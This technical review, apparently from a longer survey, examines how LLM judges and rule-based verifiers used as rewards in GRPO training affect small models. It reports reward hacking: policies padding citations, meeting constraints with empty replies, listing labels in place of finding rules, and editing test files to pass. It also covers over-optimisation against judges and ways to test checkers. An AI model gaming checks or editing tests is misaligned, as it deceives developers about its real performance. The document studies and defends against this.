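Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures come from *VerifyBench* by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), which is not the benchmark of the same name by Li and colleagues. Yan's benchmark contains 2,000 responses with reference answers, and exactly half of the responses are correct. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a different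 verifier in each run.

On a half-correct test set, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives the last column.

| Verifier | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 0.22 |
| Math-Verify (rule) | 67% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 95% | 0.90 |

The two most accurate verifiers produced clear gains on three mathematics benchmarks, but less accurate ones could make the policy worse. No verifier had an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so if there is a threshold, it could lie anywhere in that gap.

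Accuracy alone also doesn't easily explain the harm. Every J in the table is positive, so if the errors were random, all five verifiers should have improved the policy, though at different speeds. A judge with a J of 0.62 that lowers the policy's accuracy probably makes errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Math-Verify's 67% is misleading for a different reason, which is that it was right on 86% of numerical answers but on little more than half of the multiple-choice and worded ones, which are less common in mathematics training.

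Yan and colleagues also ran 12 judges with and without the reference answer. Removing it lowered accuracy by 6 to 19 percentage points for all but the weakest judge, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. A developer without reference answers may therefore have no small judge as accurate as the ones that helped in training.

The verifier's accuracy also mattered in an offline test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on stored solutions that a verifier had accepted. Solutions chosen by GPT-oss 20B produced a better model than those chosen by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was 73% accurate as a verifier. The model being trained could not exploit either verifier, because another model had already written the solutions.

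Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared judges with an exact grader in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the short Python problems in MBPP. Each judge read a program and predicted which of three unit tests it would pass. The researchers then evaluated the policy by running the real tests.

| Grader used in training | Best validation score | Share of the exact grader's gain |
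|---|---|---|
| None | 0.487 | |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 53% |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 93% |
| Real unit tests | 0.900 | 100% |

Training with the weaker judge achieved just over half of the possible improvement, and training with the stronger judge achieved nearly all of it. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the judges may differ in more than accuracy.

### Twelve judges on the same questions

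Plesner and colleagues made the largest comparison in their later study. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train the three Qwen3 policies. All three policies trained on medical questions, but only the largest also trained on legal and financial ones.

Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as references. Each judge's F1 measures how well its verdicts on a fixed set of responses matched theirs. The same three models later scored the trained policies, and the table gives the average scores on hard medical questions.

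| Judge | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
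| Ministral 14B | 0.69 | 0.29 | – | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.27 | – | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Excluding Qwen3 8B and LFM2, the judges' F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.83, and the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them scored between 0.27 and 0.34. The rank correlation between F1 and policy score is about 0.6, so F1 is somewhat informative, but ranking judges by F1 puts some important pairs in the wrong order. GPT-oss 20B had a slightly higher F1 than Gemma 4 26B, but the policy trained with it scored 0.06 lower. On a mix of hard and ordinary medical questions, GPT-oss 20B had an F1 of 0.81 and Grok 4.20 had 0.71, yet their policies scored 0.37 and 0.46, respectively.

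These results don't fit a general threshold of 81%. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with the references on only 65% of the hard criteria, yet training with it as the judge still raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.16 to 0.29. One likely reason is that a rubric reward combines about 11 verdicts, whose errors partly cancel, while a mathematics reward depends on one. The references are also imperfect. Any two agreed on 84% to 91% of criteria, so a judge that agrees with them 85% of the time is about as close to them as they are to one another.

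On the financial questions, the judge GPT-oss 120B had an F1 of 0.76, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.38. Policies trained with six other judges scored 0.45 or 0.46, including the one trained with Qwen3 Next 80B, which had an F1 of 0.66. By the end of the GPT-oss 120B run, 96% of the policy's responses hit the length limit, up from 9% at the start, a change that an F1 measured on fixed responses can't predict.

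Plesner and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a cheap judge for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Gemma 4 26B came within 1 point of the best judge on average and delivered 95% of the available improvement. The cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy came within 2.7 points and delivered 82%. It did worst on the mixed medical questions, where it fell 6.2 points short of the best judge and delivered less than half of the improvement. The result for Gemma is optimistic because the researchers picked it after seeing how well the policies trained with it did.

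Always choosing the cheapest judge also delivered 82% of the improvement, and requiring an F1 of at least 0.70 lowered this to 79%. The requirement did not help partly because the cheapest judge in the pool was usually GPT-oss 20B, which is fairly capable.

### Judges that made the policy worse

LFM2's judgments matched the references on 52% of the hard criteria, and its precision and recall imply a J of about 0.08. Training with LFM2 as the judge still improved the 8-billion-parameter policy slightly on hard questions, but it lowered the smallest policy's score from 0.08 to 0.03. The smallest policy's average response shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

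Qwen3 8B is a more troubling judge because the policies trained with it got worse despite its F1 of 0.76. The policy that started from the same model fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, since the 4-billion-parameter policy also fell from 0.15 to 0.09 with this judge, and the 1.7-billion-parameter policy fell from 0.08 to 0.06.

J would not have identified this judge either. Its value, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, is about 0.55 for Qwen3 8B, close to the 0.58 for Gemma 4 26B, which trained one of the best policies. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. One possible cause is missing verdicts. In the screening test, Qwen3 8B gave no usable answer on 8% of criteria after three attempts, the highest rate among the 12 judges.

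Accuracy looks much more useful when this one judge is left out. It then accounts for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge, and F1 accounts for 47%. With the judge included, no single measure that Plesner and colleagues tried accounts for more than about a tenth of that variation for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

Smaller policies also seem to need a better judge. On the mixed medical questions, 11 of 12 judges raised the 8-billion-parameter policy above its starting score, but only 3 of 11 (the two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash) did so for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The starting scores are uncertain, however. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on this set than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model (0.38 versus 0.33), and 40 ordinary questions carry 62% of the weight.

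### What the comparison leaves open

No policy was trained on verdicts from the three expensive reference judges, so the "best judge" is only the best of those that completed a training run. A near-perfect judge might train a much better policy, so the study can't rule out that reward quality limits the gains. It shows only that, within this pool, paying more for a judge or choosing one with a higher F1 often improved the policy little.

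Plesner and colleagues also ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance. They used the same references to measure the judges' F1 and to score the policies, so a preference shared by a judge and the references could make F1 look more predictive of policy quality than it is.

### More accurate graders that added little

Chen, Yu and colleagues (*xVerify*, 2025) trained verifiers on about 43,000 labelled responses. All of them were more than 95% accurate, including on unfamiliar question sets. On Yan and colleagues' benchmark, xVerify models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters were right 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Math-Verify. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with xVerify as the reward scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with Math-Verify.

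Gupta and Joshi note that policies learn to add the boxed answer that Math-Verify looks for. This leaves a better verifier fewer mistakes to correct, which is part of the explanation. The benchmarks also include multiple-choice answers and answers written in words, where the rule is weakest.

Gupta and Joshi report that training with a judge that grades by checklist produced better policies than training with specialised reward models, even though the reward models were more accurate on RewardBench.

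Xie and colleagues found a similar reversal when they used probes on four sizes of model to train the same policy.

| Probe's model | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Trained policy's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |

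The most accurate probe trained the worst policy. The intervals for the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter probes barely overlap, but they account only for variation from the choice of 100 test questions. Each probe had one training run, so another seed could change the exact order.

### Why differences within a group matter

GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, so a grading error matters only if it changes those comparisons. Suppose four rollouts answer one question and actually meet 5, 4, 4 and 3 of its five equally weighted criteria. Three hypothetical judges each get 16 of the 20 verdicts right. Judge A marks every criterion as met. Judge B misses one satisfied criterion in every rollout. Judge C misses three satisfied criteria in the best rollout and wrongly credits one in the worst.

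| Rollout | Truly met | A: count | A: advantage | B: count | B: advantage | C: count | C: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1.41 | 2 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 4 | +0.58 |

All three judges are 80% accurate. Judge A provides no training signal, Judge B gives exactly the same advantages as a perfect judge, and Judge C penalizes the best response. F1 ranks them in the wrong order, with 0.89 for A, 0.87 for C and 0.86 for B.

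A coarse judge can fail in the same way without making any errors. If it reports only whether a response meets at least three criteria, it judges all four rollouts correctly but gives them the same reward.

In earlier code experiments, Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the unit-test results in four different ways to test whether the pattern of errors matters when the error rate is fixed. When an error affected every rollout in a group alike, Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.891 or 0.893, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. When errors affected rollouts or single tests independently, it was 0.864 or 0.854. The independent errors lowered the score about five times as much, and GLM4 9B showed a similar pattern. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds.

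Groups in which every rollout is correct probably explain part of the difference. An error that affects all eight rollouts alike leaves them tied, so it causes no update. If each rollout independently has a 10% chance of a wrong grade, 57% of these groups will contain at least one false rejection. A lone rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65, even though it is also correct.

Xie and colleagues suggest that too little spread within groups held back their larger probes. They examined eight groups of four rollouts at step 800 for three of the reward judges.

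| Reward judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 12.5% |

The 8-billion-parameter probe gave almost every rollout the maximum reward. Standard GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so a gap of 0.0005 can still produce full-sized advantages, even if the gap reflects a quirk of the probe rather than the quality of the response.

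Saturation may be a result of the poor learning as well as a cause of it. The measurements come from the end of training, when the policy had already learned to satisfy the probe. GPT-4o gave that policy an average score of 0.506, so the probe's rewards were far too high as well as too similar. Measurements from the first few steps would show whether the rewards were too similar before the poor learning began.

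*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives the starting policy's responses nearly equal rewards, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly during training, however accurate the reward model is. How much the rewards vary depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. The proof covers ordinary policy-gradient training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can compensate for rewards that are close together but correctly ordered, though not for ties or wrong orderings.

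### What to measure before choosing a judge

The F1 in the 12-judge comparison counts every criterion equally and doesn't test whether a judge orders competing responses correctly. A developer can measure that directly:

1. Sample several rollouts per prompt from the policy that will be trained, using the same group size as in training.
2. Grade them with the candidate judge and with a more trusted grader, and combine the verdicts with the weights that training will use.
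3. Count the groups in which the candidate gives every rollout the same or nearly the same reward.
4. Compute the advantages from each grader and the correlation between the two sets, counting a tied group as zero if the trusted grader saw differences.

In the invented example, the correlation is 0 for Judge A, 1 for Judge B and −0.82 for Judge C. Using Opus to grade eight rollouts for each of 50 prompts would cost about $53 at the prices given earlier. None of these studies measured this correlation, so it is unproven as a predictor of training results, but it reflects how GRPO works more closely than F1 does.

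A more direct test is to train with each candidate judge for perhaps 50 steps and have the trusted grader score the model's responses to held-out prompts. That would have been long enough to reveal the problem with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, whose answers shrank to one token. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording a trusted score beside the training reward throughout the run. They also advise measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of the run, and reporting how often the judge returns no valid verdict.

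## How small models exploit rule-based rewards

A rule can work as its programmer intended and still reward bad responses. A program often can't test directly whether an answer is good, so it tests for a feature that good answers usually have, such as a pair of tags, a citation or a correct label. If the policy can produce that feature without a good answer, training will reinforce bad responses that have it. Errors of this kind, which the policy can trigger, did the most damage in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

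### Rewarding the form of a response

In the simplest example, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was rewarded only for using the required answer tags, whether or not its answer was right. This was one run in the GSM8K testbed that compared three answer extractors.

| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the required format | 43.8% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Correct answers | 22.8% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

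Most of the drop in accuracy happened in the first 20 steps, while the policy was learning to use the tags. The reward didn't penalise working through the problem, so it isn't obvious why the drop was so large. One possible reason is that a response without working is more likely to reach the closing tag before the 512-token limit. This was a single run.

The collapse doesn't always happen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses Qwen2.5-Math models that improved on standard benchmarks even when they were rewarded only for format, and attributes the gains to memorised answers.

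Format rewards are safer when correct answers are rewarded more than format. *DeepSeek-R1* gave accuracy and format equal weight, and the testbed's mixed reward improved both. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses a GSM8K reward that gives 2.0 for a correct answer and up to 1.7 for having the tags, structure, a number and some reasoning. A wrong answer with full format credit therefore scores 1.7, and a correct one scores 3.7. Once every rollout gets full format credit, the 1.7 cancels out within the group.

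The coding reward in the same recipe is riskier. It gives 1.0 for passing all the tests and up to 2.1 for other properties, including 1.0 for code that isn't trivial. A correct but very simple program without the tags could score 1.5, less than a wrong program that is elaborate and well formatted.

### Rewarding the look of expertise

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that ignored the answer. A program counted each response's citations, legal terms and words, and measured how far each count was from the untrained model's average, in standard deviations:

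reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Over 476 steps, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer.

While the reward stayed flat, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses that gave an answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Under this scoring, a policy that guesses at random and one that never answers both average zero. The test results imply that the true reward fell only from about +0.10 to +0.03, so tracking accuracy would have revealed the problem much sooner.

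Truncation may explain most of the collapse. The program rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, but responses had a limit of 256 tokens and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. As responses grew, the limit cut many of them off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy also learned to avoid answering, though a test with a higher limit could show whether it did. They suggest putting the answer first and capping the length reward below the limit.

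The bonus for a correct answer would have had to exceed 2 to make short answers competitive, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about +1.0.

The policy also produced about ten times as many citations. A plausibility check passed all 12 case names in one sample of responses, but it required only that each party's name have at least three characters. Catching invented cases would require looking up the names in a database.

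### Meeting constraints without answering the request

A more common reward checks whether a response follows instructions about its length, keywords or format. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues trained models on requests with one to five such instructions and rewarded each response for the share it followed. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The table shows averages across these five setups on IFBench, a test of instructions that a program can check. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request.

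| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Constraint reward with a likelihood bonus | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Large models give such responses too. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Its response to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33 out of 10.

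A constraint can make a good answer harder to write, so some loss of quality may be unavoidable. But the last row of the table shows that models can satisfy more constraints without getting worse at answering. Yoon and colleagues achieved this by measuring how likely the starting model was to write a response given only the request. A reply such as "0 1 2 3 4" is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

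Before training, the starting model writes one response with the constraints and one without them. The likelihoods of these two responses set a lower and an upper bound. A rollout between the bounds earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A rollout below the lower bound earns only the ordinary reward, and one above the upper bound earns nothing. The upper bound is necessary because likelihood is also a proxy. When the researchers rewarded likelihood without a limit, the policy produced repeated phrases, which are highly predictable.

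Models trained with the likelihood bonus kept only 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction, though part of the lost gain presumably came from responses that didn't answer the request. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, models trained with the bonus beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained without it did so in only 14. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) had earlier reduced the same problem by adding a reward model's score, but that method requires running another model during training. The bonus needs at most one extra pass through the frozen starting model.

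### Passing the check without finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic task in which the policy reads descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that determines which ones go east. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good response is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the submitted rule to the trains and compares the labels it produces with the correct ones, so it also accepts "train0 goes east", which only lists the label.

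Renaming the trains exposes this shortcut. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but the list doesn't. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renames the trains. With the original checker, the training reward and the reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the reward under renaming stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

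The released version of Olmo-3-7B used no shortcuts on 1,000 of these tasks, which suggests that the shortcuts came from training against this checker. GPT-5 nano used shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, and the larger GPT-5 used them on one.

The policy can also cheat by changing the checker. *Countdown-Code* (2026) asks a model to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and lets it edit both its solution file and the test file. A rollout counts as a hack if the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that reinforcement learning alone led two of eight models to hack. In another experiment, six models first imitated examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Making the test file read-only would remove this loophole.

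### Seven faults compared with an exact grader

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven grading faults on one task, in which Qwen3-4B had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a program could work out exactly which features determined the decision. The exact reward was the F1 score of the features the explanation cited, minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision.

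If three features determine a decision and the policy cites eight, including those three, recall is 1, precision is 3/8, and F1 is 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features suffice to determine the decision would give this answer full marks.

All the policies started with a true score of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two seeds.

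| Fault in the grader | Final true score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Checks only recall | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | Almost no learning signal |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | Improved slightly less |
| Misreads 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | Got worse |
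| Misreads 30% | 0.641 | Got worse |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses an old policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Uses an LLM judge to find the cited features | 0.865 | No clear harm |

Only the sufficiency and recall faults led to hacking. Policies trained with these faults went from citing about five or six features to between seven and nine, because the reward did not penalize extra ones. Their explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring length would not have revealed the padding. The grader that checked only the decision gave all rollouts in a group the same reward in 137 of 150 steps, since the policy nearly always got the decision right.

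With random error rates of 15% or more, the policies ended about as badly as the hacked ones, although Arunkumar and colleagues describe such errors as diluting the signal. If each of ten features has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. These errors produced low training rewards, so a developer would see that something was wrong, whereas the hacked sufficiency grader gave its policy 0.94 when the true score was 0.667.

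It is uncertain how much hacking lowers the final score. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the sufficiency grader always led to a lower score than exact rewards did, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. For Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, the gap was only 0.02 when the model started out weak at the task, but 0.09 when it had more supervised training first. A small model may therefore need to be somewhat competent at the task before it can exploit the grader.

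### Testing a checker before training

A developer can look for such loopholes without training anything. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs:

1. Generate responses that are wrong in known ways. One might contain the right number in its working but end with a different answer, and another might be a program that prints the expected output instead of returning it.
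2. Grade them with both a permissive checker and a stricter one.
3. Examine the responses that only the permissive checker accepts, since each is a possible exploit.
4. Fix the checker and repeat with new wrong responses, and also with correct responses written in many forms.

Ray started with deliberately faulty checkers. One mathematics checker took the first number in a response as the answer and accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. For code, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed output, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests. The wrong responses were templates written to fool the checkers, not a policy's normal output.

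The fourth step matters because a stricter checker may also reject correct answers. Ray compared Math-Verify with a stricter symbolic checker on 60 wrong and 40 correct responses. Math-Verify accepted ten of the wrong responses, and the stricter checker accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct responses, but the test covered few ways of writing a correct answer. The ten wrong responses that Math-Verify accepted contained the right value without marking it as the final answer, and some developers would call them correct.

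Strict extraction rules can reject many more correct answers on a small model's real responses. In the earlier extractor test, accepting the correct number only when it was the last number, rather than anywhere in the response, raised J from 0.81 to 0.90. Accepting only a number inside the tags lowered J to 0.31, because it prevented just three more false positives but reduced recall by another 60 points.

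A false-positive rate of zero can also mean that the checker isn't working. One open-source validator in Ray's test rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

For rewards with partial credit, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a grader prefers the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency grader did so 21% of the time and the recall grader 13%, but a grader that misread 15% of features at random did so 14% of the time, so this rate alone can't predict hacking. The direction of the errors also matters, since both hacked graders scored explanations too high on average, whereas the grader with random errors scored them too low. After these checks, a short trial run can show how often all the rewards in a group are equal.

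Tests like these can catch mistakes in a developer's reward. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, before training, its test suite found three ways to exploit a draft reward, including writing fluent reasoning without any calculation. But developers can only write tests for exploits they think of, so they still need to audit accepted responses during training, as Moya and colleagues propose.

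### How far rules resist hacking

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Gupta and Joshi found the same assumption in later work, including a paper that calls exact matching unhackable.

Exact answer matching in mathematics leaves a model little to exploit. *Countdown-Code* explains that matching the answer is nearly the same as meeting the true objective. When these checkers err, they mostly reject correct answers, and the wrong answers they accept can be limited to a narrow range. Xin changed correct answers by one and found that three of four checker configurations rejected every altered answer. The fourth allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted all the altered answers when the answer key was 10,000 or more. A policy could exploit this tolerance only by getting almost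 the right answer.

The claim is weaker if the answer is easy to guess or is only part of what the developer wants. A policy that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. In the access-policy experiment, the grader that checked only the decision was exact, but the policy learned nothing from it about giving the right reasons. For code, the claim depends on how thorough the tests are and whether the policy can edit them.

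A policy can produce tags, citations and labels and satisfy formatting constraints without doing the task, so it can exploit rewards that check only for these. Switching to an LLM judge is one remedy, but judges also make errors that a policy can exploit. Another is to fix the rule. Helff and colleagues closed the loophole in their rule-based check by renaming the trains before running it.

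## How small models over-optimise against a judge

A judge scores the whole response rather than checking for a tag or a citation, so a developer can't easily list the bad responses it will accept. The model still learns to produce some of them during training, and the proxy score can then keep rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve to this pattern. They used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those proxies. The fixed model also supplied the gold score, so they could measure it throughout. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed this formula:

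gain = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL

KL is the policy's divergence from its starting model, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The constants α and β differ from proxy to proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β brings the decline forward. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain develops as follows:

| KL (nats) | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 25 | 54.6 |
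|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0 |

In general, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. In this example, a policy with a KL divergence between 4 and 16 nats keeps at least 90% of the largest gain.

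Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation. Policy size mattered less, since a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one. It treats optimisation as choosing one of many responses, whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

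The best of n random responses is on average about σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one, and always choosing it moves the policy about log n nats from its starting point. A policy that may move K nats can therefore gain at most σ√(2K). The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log 2M). The lower limit applies. Ignoring constants, and the fact that only some of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the largest possible gain grows as:

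√(min(K, log M))

Under this rule, a developer should let the policy move further only as log M grows, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M allows about 0.7 more nats. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold grader and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They selected the response each proxy scored highest among N stored responses, and found the N at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The two logarithmic fits are too close to tell apart for that proxy, but the square-root form fit better for the larger ones.

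They selected and reweighted stored responses rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. Their formula gives a ceiling that levels off, so it doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak. It also gives no budget for a prompted judge, which hasn't learned the task from a known number of comparisons.

### Small policies against judges without an answer key

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested prompted judges in October 2026. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. Each judge received a problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and was prompted to judge whether the final answer was correct. Wang computed the reward from the judge's probabilities for Yes and No. Training used eight problems per step, eight rollouts per problem, and no KL penalty.

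Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%. The table shows all 12 pairs of policy and judge, plus two control runs that rewarded correct answers. The AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns show acceptance before training and late in training.

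| Policy | Source of reward | AUC | Accuracy at step 150 | Held-out answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
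| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Correct answer | | 32% | | |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 46.5% | Not recorded | 55% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
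| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| 1.5B | Correct answer | | 65% | | |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in every pair where Wang recorded it, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. The largest average accuracy gain at any point in training was 3.7 points, about one standard error. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% while the judge came to accept nearly all its answers. By then the judge accepted 99% of wrong answers, so J, the factor by which random errors would shrink the learning signal, was at most 0.01.

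Gao and colleagues' curve rises before it falls. Wang found no detectable rise, so training against the judge seems not to have improved these policies even at first.

In the control runs, which rewarded correct answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on a larger test of 500 problems (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). This policy could therefore have improved with this training, but it didn't with the judges' rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so even a perfect reward gave no detectable improvement in 150 steps. The judges' rewards therefore explain this smaller policy's losses, since its accuracy stayed at 32% with the correct-answer reward, but not its failure to improve.

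Results would have looked better to a developer watching only the training rollouts, where accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. Training samples each token at random, whereas the held-out test takes the most likely token. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers to held-out problems had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 points for the larger one, but the most likely answers had barely changed. The policies had mostly learned to give their usual answers more consistently. This also happened early in the control runs, so it isn't a sign of reward hacking.

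### Which judges held up better

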